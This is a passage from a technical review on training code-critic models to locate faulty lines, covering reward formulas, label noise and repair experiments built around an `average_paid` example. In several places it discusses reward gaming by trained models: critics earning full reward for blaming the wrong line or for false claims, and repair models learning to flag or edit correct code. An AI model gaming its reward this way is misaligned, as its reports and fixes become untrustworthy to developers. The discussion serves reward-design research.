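| Location | line 5, `count -= 1` | line 9, `return total / count` |
| What is wrong there | subtracts one for a refunded order, although `count` should be the number of paid orders | divides by zero |
| Short failing input | (10,F), (20,T) | (10,F), (20,T) |
| Value produced | `count` is 0 after the second order | division by zero |
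| Value intended | `count` is 1, and the function returns 10 | no exception |

The first target, written as a critique, is "Line 5 subtracts one from `count` for each refunded order, but `count` should be the number of paid orders. For (10,F), (20,T), `count` ends at 0 instead of 1, so line 9 divides by zero. The function should return 10."

Both targets describe the program accurately, but a guard on line 9 satisfies only the one that mentions just the symptom. It fails the other because that target requires a return value of 10.

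Software can fill in most of the fields. The failing test supplies the input and the correct return value. A tool gets the two values of `count` by running the faulty and patched programs on the same input and comparing their variables after line 5. A language model then writes the claim from these facts and the patch. The claim is the hardest field to check because a tool can't verify an explanation by running the code, as it can with the numbers.

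Test D can't be shortened, because the task requires a paid order and triggering the defect requires a refunded one. A second record from test E would still be useful, because the same claim about line 5 appears there without a division by zero. A critic trained on both records is less likely to associate the claim with crashes.

The location should include the text of the statement as well as its line number, in case the critic miscounts lines.

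### Ties, sets of lines and missing code

In the six-line version of the function, coverage gives lines 2 to 6 the same score. Labelling one arbitrarily would be wrong four times out of five. Labelling all five reflects the evidence, but a critic could then match the label by flagging the whole function body. The remaining option is to leave the location blank.

When several lines tie and the location is left blank, the critic shouldn't be trained to answer "cannot tell". The tie means only that coverage couldn't separate the lines, and language models that have the tests can usually find the faulty one. A critic trained to abstain in these cases would miss defects it could find by reading the code. It is better to try another localizer, or to train the critic only on the verdict that the program is wrong, without a location.

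Some programs need several lines in the record. If line 7 also drops the cents, a complete critique names lines 5 and 7, and each line needs its own claim and its own failing input. But if one patch confirms line 5 and a rival patch confirms line 9 by recounting the paid orders, the critic should get credit for naming either line. The record therefore has to specify whether the critic must find all the listed lines or any one of them.

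When a defect is a missing statement, its location is the place where the statement should go. Suppose line 5 correctly reads `pass`, and the model left out the statement that adds one to `count` for a paid order. The location is then "after line 7, inside the `else` block", and the claim is that nothing counts the paid orders. The order (10,F) alone shows the defect, because `count` is 0 where it should be 1. A grader could accept either line 7 or the gap after it. The confirmation step would have to let the patch writer insert a statement, which isn't possible under a strict rule that only allows replacing one statement with another. A tool can create more examples by deleting statements from correct programs, because the exact location of each gap is then known.

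### Claims the critic could have worked out

The pipeline uses tests, patches and perhaps a reference solution, but the finished critic may be given only the task and the code. A target such as "this fails test E" would then train the critic to cite a test that isn't in its input. The claim "for paid orders of 10 and 20 and a refunded order of 30, the function returns 30 instead of 15" describes the same failure in a way that a reader can check by hand.

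Unstated requirements are harder to notice. Suppose a strong test expects the mean rounded to two decimals, but the task doesn't mention rounding. A localizer could correctly report that line 9 doesn't round. A critic trained on that record would learn to demand behavior that nobody asked for, and a reviewer would reasonably call that inventing bugs.

*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) provides evidence that this kind of leak does harm. Its method builds training examples for agents that fix GitHub issues. It uses the developer's fix to choose and rewrite the agent's steps, but the agent in training never sees the fix. Each rewritten step may name only files and functions that appeared in the agent's earlier observations, and a language model must judge that the step's reasoning follows from those observations.

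When the researchers removed these checks, the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that a 32-billion-parameter model resolved fell from 50.4% to 43.2%. A smaller model's share fell by 8.2 points. The examples were long sequences of actions, so the effect on one-sentence critiques could be quite different. Still, both checks are easy to adapt. A second model could receive only the task and the program and judge whether the claim follows from them. It would probably reject some true claims about difficult bugs, so a person should read a sample of the rejections.

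### Correct programs as negatives

If every program in the training set has a defect, the critic can learn to always report one. Repair models already behave a bit like this. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) asked models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol left only 48.0% of them unchanged. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, left 30.6% unchanged at first, but only 19.3% after reinforcement learning on faulty programs alone, with a reward for passing tests.

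The usual remedy is to add correct programs to the training data. *Can we learn from developer mistakes?* (Richter, 2022) describes RealiT, a localizer that can choose either a token of the program or "no bug" as its location. Correct and faulty programs appeared equally often in its training. The best correct program to pair with a faulty one is probably its own repaired version. If `average_paid` appears once with `count -= 1` on line 5 and once with `pass` in its place, the critic can't tell the two apart by length, style or topic.

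It also helps to include correct code that looks odd, such as the double negations that misled models in Daxerer and colleagues' study. Training on a version of `average_paid` with `if not (not refunded):` on line 4 and `pass` on line 5 would penalize a critic for flagging such a condition.

A program that passes its tests may still be wrong, so weak tests put faulty programs among the negatives. `average_paid` would be a negative if A, B and C were the only tests. A lenient pass threshold has the same effect. *CRITIQUE-CODER* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) labels a program correct if it passes more than 80% of its tests, because slow tests sometimes time out on correct programs. If a suite had 30 tests and `average_paid` failed four of them, it would pass 87% and count as correct. The critic would then lose reward for pointing out the subtraction. Rerunning the timed-out tests with a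 longer limit would avoid this but take more computing time.

### What each reward checks

| Training signal | What earns the reward | Checks the named line |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | predicting whether the program passes its tests | no |
| Failure type | predicting the kind of error | no |
| Successful revision | the generator's next version passes | no |
| Planted bug | describing a defect that somebody inserted | yes, if the grader compares locations |
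| Location label | flagging the labelled line | yes |

The verdict is the easiest signal to collect. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to judge the work of coding agents, and gives it +1 if its final yes-or-no verdict agrees with the tests and −1 otherwise. Ruan and colleagues use a similar reward of 1 or 0 for a fifth of their training data, and use the rest to train the same model to write programs. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture solved 59.0% of the LiveCodeBench problems they used, 2.4 points more than with program writing alone. This score measures how well the model writes code, not whether its critiques point to the right line.

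Training on verdicts can indirectly teach a model something about where a defect is, as Stein and colleagues found with their attention probe. But when the reward depends only on the verdict, a critic that reaches the right verdict gets the same reward even if its explanation is wrong.

Cao and He reward their critic for giving the correct verdict, scoring passing programs above failing ones, and identifying the failure type. Without the failure-type term, the coder's average score fell by 1.6 points. To protect the coder from a bad critic, their method multiplies the critic's influence on each task by the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results, so scores unrelated to the results have no effect. Removing this safeguard lowered the average by 2.3 points. A similar safeguard may be useful for critics that name lines, at least while the locations they give are unreliable.

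Training a critic on successful revisions, as Xie, Chen and colleagues do, comes closer to the purpose of a critique, but the tests check only the revised program. Suppose a critic writes "line 9 is wrong, check how you handle refunds", and the generator fixes the bug by replacing the subtraction on line 5. All five tests pass, and the critic gets the full reward even though line 9 was correct.

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues used planted bugs, whose locations are known, to train CriticGPT. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), CriticGPT's critiques won 63% of comparisons with human critiques on code containing natural errors. So a critic trained with planted bugs can be useful on natural ones, although the comparisons measured preference rather than how often CriticGPT named the right line.

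Adding real bugs to the training data can help a lot. Richter first trained RealiT on mutants, up to 100 for each function, and then on about 33,000 real bug fixes. It located nearly twice as many real bugs as it did when trained on mutants alone. All of these bugs could be fixed by changing a single token, so the result doesn't cover missing code or a wrong algorithm.

### A reward for the right location

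A location reward should also discourage the critic from flagging everything. Here is a simple formula, meant only as an illustration. Let F be the set of lines the critic flags and D the set of labelled lines:

R = |F ∩ D| / |D| − λ × |F \ D|

The first term is the share of labelled lines that the critic found. The second subtracts λ for every flagged line outside the label. For `average_paid`, with line 5 as the label and λ = 0.5, the rewards are:

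| Flagged lines | Reward |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 |
| 5 and 9 | 0.5 |
| none | 0 |
| 9 | −0.5 |
| all nine | −3 |

With a single labelled line, flagging one more line raises the expected reward only if the probability that it is the labelled one exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is one in three here. With λ = 1 the threshold would be 50%, and two lines can't both exceed it, so flagging a second line would never help. On a correct program D is empty and the first term is undefined, so the designer has to set a separate reward for flagging nothing.

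Researchers have used other location rewards for models that search for bugs. *From Codebase to Culprit (C2C)* (2026) uses separate agents to find the faulty file, function and line. The line agent's reward depends on how high it ranks the faulty line, and is zero unless the file and function were right. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends ranking measures whenever the goal is an ordered list of suspicious code. A critic that comments on one place gains little from a ranking reward, because readers see only its first choice.

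Zhan and colleagues tested a reward similar to the one in the illustration, although their model writes repairs, not critiques. The reward gives credit for a fault if the tests pass when the model's edit replaces the known repair of that fault. Recall is the share of faults repaired, and precision is the share of edited lines that the repair needed. Their harmonic mean (F1) makes up one third of the reward, and passing the tests makes up the rest. A passing fix that edits three lines when one was enough has a precision of 1/3 and an F1 of 0.5, so its reward before normalization is 0.83 instead of 1.

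The training set contained 5,274 programs with synthetic one-line bugs. These are the results for Qwen3.5-4B on programs it had not trained on:

| Reward | Faulty programs repaired | Precision of edits | Lines edited | Correct programs left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 | 30.6% |
| Tests only | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% |
| Tests and a penalty for long edits | 53.3% | 58.6% | 3.7 | 43.3% |
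| Tests and location | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% |

The location term improved precision without reducing the number of repairs. It also made the model more likely to leave correct programs alone, even though its training set contained no correct programs. A 9-billion-parameter model repaired 62.5% of the programs when trained with the location reward and 63.9% when trained with the tests-only reward, a difference within the variation between runs.

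When Zhan and colleagues replaced F1 with precision alone, the small model repaired 52.3% of the programs. With recall alone it repaired 57.2%, but its precision fell to 52.2%. A critic's reward would involve the same trade-off. The critic would flag too many lines if the reward had no penalty for extra ones, and would miss defects if the penalty were too large.

A location reward does not check what the critic says about the defect, so a critic could write "line 5 should add one for refunded orders" and earn the full reward even if that is wrong. One way to catch this is to make the critic also fill in the record's other fields, which give an input and the values that the faulty program and a correct one produce on it. A tool can then run both programs on that input and compare the results with the stated values.

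### How much to pay for "no bug"

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied this reward for critics that supply a failing input without identifying the faulty line. Two small code models read short Python functions, half of them correct and half with one planted change. A model could call a function correct, which earned a reward of b without any check, or call it buggy and give an input. The second answer earned r if the function's result on that input differed from the correct version's.

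Let p be the share of the model's inputs that pass this check. On a faulty program, reporting a bug earns pr on average, while calling the program correct always earns b. Reporting bugs therefore earns more on average only if pr is greater than b. For one of the two models, p was 0.735 before reinforcement learning, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b.

This comparison leaves out the correct programs. Every update that reinforces the answer "correct" on those programs also makes the model more likely to give that answer on faulty ones. When pr/b was only slightly above 1, bug reports on faulty programs fell almost to zero before they recovered.

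Rewarding bug reports too heavily causes the opposite problem. At pr/b = 2, both models classified correct programs as correct about as often as before training. At pr/b = 3, one did so for only 45% of correct programs and the other for 52%. These false alarms received no reward, but reinforcing "buggy" on faulty programs made the models output "buggy" on similar correct ones.

A developer who trains a critic on mined failures can use the strong tests to check most "correct" verdicts. The pipeline can withhold b whenever a program fails a test, so the critic earns b for calling a faulty program correct only when the tests miss the defect. The pipeline can still reward bug reports too heavily, so the developer should track throughout training how often the critic flags correct programs.

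The same arithmetic applies to abstaining. If "I cannot tell which line" earns a reward of b and the right line earns r, naming a line has the higher expected reward only when the critic's chance of being right, p, exceeds b/r. With b at 0.3 and r at 1, the critic should name a line whenever it is more than 30% sure. Bottman and Oblomkov found that the threshold also held for a model that could answer "I don't know" to school math problems. When pr/b was above 1, training never ended with the model abstaining on nearly everything.

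### Evidence from noisy line labels

We found no study that trains a critic on lines a localizer found in a model's own failures, so this step is untested. Some work comes close. *Less is More* (2025) trained a small model to locate bugs from code diffs, and it did much better than GPT-4o when people compared the models' locations with their own. FLARE's localizer learned from natural failures, but its labels came from comparisons with correct programs, and it returns scores without explanations. The closest evidence on rewards for individual lines comes from models that write or repair code.

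Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, made line labels by editing correct solutions to short Python exercises. A language model rewrote one line at a time, either changing what the line did or trying to preserve its behavior. The researchers then ran the tests on the whole program and labeled the code up to and including the rewritten line negative if a test failed and positive otherwise. They used these labels to train a reward model that scores each line a generator writes.

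Each exercise came with only three tests, and some wrong rewritten lines passed them, so Ye and colleagues had language models write more tests. If a tool planted the subtraction in a correct `average_paid` and ran only tests A and B, the faulty line would also get a positive label.

Ye and colleagues report that rewarding individual lines improved the pass rate over rewarding only the finished program, by 5.1% in one place and 4.4% in another. The two reward models learned from different data, as they acknowledge, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the line labels.

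Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BOOSTAPR*, trained a model to repair GitHub issues and used a second model to distribute the reward over the edited parts of each patch, called spans. The labels for this second model follow a few rules:

- If the patch passes the tests, every span gets a positive label.
- If it fails and the stack trace leads to some of the edited code, the spans there get a negative label and the others stay neutral.
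- If the trace gives no clear assertion, spans in the functions it lists get lower scores.
- If the patch can't be applied at all, every span gets the same fallback label.

These rules can easily mislabel edits to `average_paid`. Suppose a patch correctly replaces the subtraction on line 5 with `pass` but misspells `count` on line 9. The program crashes inside the function that contains both edits, so the correct repair gets a negative label along with the misspelling. If a patch passes but also adds an unnecessary guard, the guard gets a positive label.

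Li and colleagues checked 150 spans by hand, 50 for each source of labels from failing patches:

| Source of the label | Share of labels from failing patches | Agreement with manual judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Stack trace | 62% | 82% |
| Functions in the trace | 27% | 64% |
| Fallback | 11% | 94% |

With these shares as weights, about 78% of the labels would agree with a person's judgment. The audit did not cover passing patches, where every edit counts as good.

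Even with these labels, distributing the reward by span raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved from 38.3% to 40.7%, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 1.2 to 3.6 points. The gain was 3.6 points on issues that resembled training examples with good stack-trace labels, and 1.1 points on those that resembled only examples with the rougher labels. This suggests that more accurate labels help more, though the two groups of issues may differ in other ways.

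Li and colleagues then gave 80 hand-made labels five times the normal weight, and the result rose from 40.7% to 42.1%. The gain is large for so few labels, but it is only about seven of the 500 issues, and they report no confidence interval. Two versions of a model can differ on many more issues than that. In one run, adding the span rewards led the model to solve 30 new issues and fail on 18 that it had solved without them.

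## Whether naming the line helps the model that revises the code

A developer who trains a critic to name faulty lines usually wants another model, the *reviser*, to act on the critique. After reading that line 5 of `average_paid` wrongly subtracts refunded orders, the reviser might replace the subtraction. But it might also have fixed the function without the critique, by rereading the code or writing a new version from the task description. An experiment therefore has to compare the reviser's repairs with those it makes when nobody names the line.

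### A fresh attempt, a localized edit and a random edit

Jha ran such a comparison on the 177 failed programs that had a usable spectrum under the strong tests. Each program went through three procedures, with 16 attempts each:

- **Fresh attempt:** the model receives only the original task and writes a new program. It doesn't see the failed program or any test result.
- **Localized edit:** software deletes the block of lines with the highest Ochiai score, and the model fills the gap between the code before and after it.
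- **Random edit:** software deletes an equally long block of executable code somewhere else, and the model fills that gap.

The random edit is a control. If it did as well as the localized edit, any success would come from making a small change, not from choosing the right place. Before running the trial, Jha specified that the localized edit had to beat both alternatives, lead the random edit by at least five percentage points, and repeat the result in two model families. The localized edit did not meet this standard.

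| Procedure | Programs solved within 16 attempts | Attempts that passed | Attempts that reproduced the failed program | Passed, among attempts that changed something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt | 49 | 10.1% | 10.2% | 11.3% |
| Localized edit | 12 | 4.3% | 48.9% | 8.5% |
| Random edit | 2 | 1.1% | 41.4% | 1.9% |

Fresh attempts solved 40 programs that localized edits did not, and missed only three that localized edits solved. This comparison leaves out one of the 177 programs, which had no fresh attempts. On the other 176, 4.4% of localized edits passed. Localized edits did better than the placebo of random edits, solving 11 programs that random edits did not and missing one that random edits solved.

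Those counts pool three models, but Jha's main analysis treats each model separately because they are not interchangeable samples from one population. The table shows the difference in pass rate, in percentage points. The Mistral results come from a later replication on 62 other programs.

| Model | Programs | Localized minus random | Localized minus fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 91 | +1.3 | −7.1 |
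| Qwen3.6-27B | 52 | +2.9 | −9.1 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 34 | +8.8 | +2.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 62 | +0.6 | −11.3 |

The loss to fresh attempts is statistically clear in both Qwen models and in Mistral. Gemma shows no clear difference, but a test on 34 programs was unlikely to reveal a small one. All four models show a lead over random edits, but it isn't significant in Mistral, or in any of the original three after correction for testing several models. The location probably carries some information, but this trial doesn't establish that.

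A localized edit takes about 22 generated tokens, compared with 371 for a fresh attempt. But 16 localized edits together solved 6.8% of the programs, while a single fresh attempt solved 10.1% and used only slightly more tokens than all 16 edits. Localized edits have an advantage only when the token budget is too small for one fresh attempt.

A deployed repair tool would have only the public tests, and limiting the comparison to those tests left 44 programs. On these, 10.7% of localized edits and 12.4% of fresh attempts passed. Neither this difference nor localized edits' lead over random edits was significant after correction.

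### Why the localized edits repeated themselves

In almost half of the localized edits, the model put back exactly the text that the software had deleted. `average_paid` shows how this can happen. With line 5 missing, the model sees `if refunded:` above the gap, and below it an `else:` branch that adds one to `count`. The model wrote `count -= 1` there the first time, and the surrounding code still suggests that line. Unlike a critique, a gap also doesn't indicate that the missing text was wrong.

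Localized edits produced 0.23 distinct programs per attempt, versus 0.83 for fresh attempts, so repeating the edits added little. Localized edits solved 12 programs, six of which passed on at least 15 of the 16 attempts. Fresh attempts solved 49, but only two passed that often.

Repetition doesn't explain the whole loss, since localized edits still did worse than fresh attempts when Jha counted only attempts that changed the program. Jha also widened the gap by two lines on each side for 155 programs. The median edit grew from one line to five, and exact copies fell below 5%. The wider gap helped Qwen3.6, hurt Gemma and hardly affected Qwen2.5-Coder, but the edits still did worse than fresh attempts.

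Two other features of the trial put the localized edit at a disadvantage. The location comes from coverage, so it may be wrong. The model also can't change anything outside the gap, so even a perfect location is not enough if the program needs a second correction or a different algorithm. The trial is therefore good evidence against replacing only the lines that coverage selects, but weaker evidence against telling a model which line looks wrong.

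### The line as advice

FLARE uses the line as advice. Yao and colleagues run the program on the public tests, and if it fails, they send the revising model the task, the program, the test failure and the line their diagnostic model ranks highest. The prompt describes this line only as possibly relevant to the failure. The revising model writes a complete new version, so it can change any line, add missing code or start again. The cycle repeats for up to five rounds.

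To find out what the line contributes, Yao and colleagues removed parts of the prompt for GPT-4o-mini. They tested it on 175 tasks from LiveCodeBench and on the 1,140 tasks of BigCodeBench, which require practical use of software libraries. These are the shares of tasks it solved, with either one or ten revisions per round:

| Feedback | LiveCodeBench, one | LiveCodeBench, ten | BigCodeBench, one | BigCodeBench, ten |
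|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test failure only | 50.29% | 58.29% | 53.77% | 59.47% |
| Suspected line only | 50.86% | 55.43% | 50.35% | 58.42% |
| Both | 54.86% | 65.14% | 58.51% | 69.65% |

Without revision, the model solved 44.00% of the LiveCodeBench tasks and 36.23% of the BigCodeBench tasks. With one revision per round, giving the model the line along with the test failure gained 4.6 points on LiveCodeBench, which is only eight tasks. The gain of 4.7 points on BigCodeBench is more convincing because it is about 54 tasks.

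But the study has no control that names a random line. Naming any line might make the model examine the code more closely, or stop it from submitting nearly the same program again. This is a bigger concern with ten revisions per round, because FLARE names a different line in each one, while the ten prompts without a line are presumably identical. On a program as short as `average_paid`, ten revisions would name every line, however they were ranked.

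Another experiment by Yao and colleagues can serve as a partial control. When they scored each line by the average of its parts instead of the maximum, the system still named ten lines per round but ranked lines differently. It then solved 59.43% of the LiveCodeBench tasks and 62.54% of the BigCodeBench tasks, only 1.1 and 3.1 points more than with the test failure alone. With the usual ranking, the gains were 6.9 and 10.2 points. The choice of lines therefore seems to matter, although they don't report how accurate the averaged ranking was.

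Another baseline uses fresh attempts. The model writes ten independent programs and keeps the one that passes the most public tests. With ten revisions per round, FLARE did better than this baseline in nine of ten combinations of model and benchmark, by an average of 4.1 points on LiveCodeBench and 16.8 on BigCodeBench. These gains come from naming the line, the test feedback and the repeated rounds together. For GPT-4o-mini on LiveCodeBench, FLARE solved three more tasks than fresh attempts did and used about 12% more tokens. Revision with only the test failure solved 58.29% of tasks in that setting, compared with 63.43% for fresh attempts.

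The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, because Jha tested whether a model should rewrite only the suspected lines, while Yao and colleagues tested whether knowing a suspected line helps a model that can rewrite the whole program. In the vitamin problem, FLARE flagged the line that creates the table, and in response the model abandoned the table's design. Its new program searches for the largest amount that all three vitamins can reach within the calorie budget. Replacing only the flagged line could not have produced the new program.

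Outside short programs, a fresh attempt can also be much less effective than a targeted fix. Jha cites work by Luan and colleagues on systems of cooperating agents, where a targeted intervention repaired 20.15% of 536 failures and an unguided rerun repaired 6.90%.

### Repair systems that know the true location

Both trials used predicted lines, so some of their failures may come from wrong predictions. Other studies from 2026 avoid this problem by taking the location from the accepted fix.

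Naming the files to change helps fairly consistently. In *Loc2Repair* (Al Awad and Ivanov, 2026), three open models attempted the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified as agents that could search the project and edit any file. They resolved 44.7% of the issues without help, 48.9% and 49.1% with file names predicted by two small models, and 52.4% with the true names. Supplying the true names requires no extra model calls, so that gain can't come from extra computation by a localizer. But of the 1,500 model-issue pairs, 114 were resolved only without the true names, compared with 230 resolved only with them. Even with the true names, the agents failed on nearly half of the issues.

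The evidence for lines is much weaker. Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026), in *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, tested GPT-5-mini on the same 500 issues with 61 combinations of files, functions and lines. The model had one attempt per combination and no tools. Without any code, it resolved 18 issues. With the contents of the faulty files, it resolved 281. That difference mostly shows that a model can't repair code it has never seen. Adding more detail about the location changed little:

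| True locations supplied | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Files | 281 |
| Files and lines | 282 |
| Files and functions | 295 |
| Files, functions and lines | 299 |

The study contains twelve pairs of settings that differ only in whether the prompt marks the true lines. The effect of marking them ranged from 12 fewer issues resolved to 9 more. Sepidband and colleagues give the average change as −0.8, but the twelve differences they list add up to zero. The best of the 61 combinations resolved 317 issues, and its prompt included the true lines along with related files and functions that a model had selected. However, each combination had only one attempt per issue, so the top score among 61 is partly luck.

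In *A Study on the Impact of Fault localization Granularity*, Townsend, Pravin and colleagues (2026) also gave a repair pipeline called Agentless the true fault locations at three levels of detail. According to Jha's summary, the function level gave the best result, but the best level depended on the task.

Liu, Bigdeli and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that naming the line helps, in *Rethinking Automated Program Repair*. They collected 640 faulty C++ programs from AtCoder, a programming contest site, each with a fix of at most five lines by the same contestant. Two repair systems, both running DeepSeek-V3.2 with its reasoning mode off, had up to ten rounds to repair each program. In every condition, the systems received the task, the error message and up to three failing tests.

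| True location supplied | Repaired by ChatRepair | Repaired by CodeCorrector |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty lines | 292 | 295 |
| Block of code around them | 237 | 179 |
| None | 205 | 112 |

The true lines raised the share of repaired programs by 14 points for one system and by 29 for the other, even though the failing tests were already in the prompt. The size of the fixes may partly explain the contrast with Sepidband and colleagues' results. The issues in that study averaged about 14 faulty lines, so even a perfect label left a lot of work. Liu and colleagues also found that the location mattered most for the simplest bugs. Removing it cut the odds of a repair by about two thirds for single-line fixes. For fixes that combined four kinds of structural edit, it cut the odds by a little under half, a drop that was not statistically significant.

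The study doesn't show whether naming the line would help a stronger model as much. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the actual faulty lines for 211 of the harder programs, and it repaired 175 of them before they raised its reasoning setting. But they didn't test it without the lines or have it solve the problems from scratch. Fresh attempts could be hard to beat, since GPT-5.1 solved nearly all of Stoica and colleagues' contest problems from scratch.

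Two other studies report gains but don't establish what caused them. In *SHERLOC* (2026), repair agents received predicted locations along with written findings about the bug. The share of issues they resolved rose by an average of 5.95 percentage points, counting only the best result in each setting. *ARISE* (2026) finds that better function localization correlates with more repairs, with a rank correlation of up to 0.53, and considers this consistent with localization being the main reason for its gains. But easy bugs are easier to both locate and fix, which would produce such a correlation even if knowing the location didn't help.

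*From Finding to Fixing* (2026) separates the location of a bug from the explanation of its cause. Accurate locations reduced the tokens needed for repair but improved its success only modestly, and information about the cause could improve success further. This favors critiques like "line 5 subtracts refunded orders from the count" over "line 5 is suspicious".

### Repair success as a measure of a critique

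A critic that is rewarded for successful revisions can get full reward even when it blames the wrong line. The repair studies suggest that a true critique can also get no reward because the reviser can't carry out the repair. This was the problem in most of the failures that remained after FLARE's revisions. Repair success is therefore only an indirect measure of whether a critique is true.

A strong reviser makes the measure less sensitive to whether a critique names the right line. Suppose it repairs `average_paid` 95% of the time after a critique of line 5, and 90% of the time after a critique that wrongly blames line 9. If each critique gets one revision, both earn the same reward in 86% of cases. The correct critique scores higher in 9.5% and the wrong one in 4.5%. With a weaker reviser that succeeds 50% of the time after the correct critique and 10% after the wrong one, the correct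 critique scores higher in 45% of cases and the wrong one in 5%.

A developer might therefore train the critic with a reviser that often fails without help. But the reviser can be too weak to use a correct critique. When Jha repeated the trial with models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, about two thirds of their edited programs weren't valid Python, and the localized edit fixed only one of roughly 260 programs.

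Controls like Jha's could make the reward more informative. The pipeline would run the reviser with the critique, with a version that names a random line, and with no critique, then reward the critic only for the improvement over the other two. This needs several revisions per condition, so it takes at least three times as much compute. It would stop rewarding critics for repairs that the reviser could have made alone. But critics would still be rewarded for a false claim that happens to prompt a good rewrite, so the pipeline would need to check the location and the stated values separately.

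A critique can also be useful without increasing the number of repairs. In Liu and colleagues' study, 54% of the lines in CodeCorrector's repaired programs came from the original program when the tool was given no fault location, and 85% did when it was given the true faulty lines. For ChatRepair, the share rose from 85% to 92%. A person reviewing the patch then has fewer changes to read, but a critic rewarded only for passing tests gets no credit for this.
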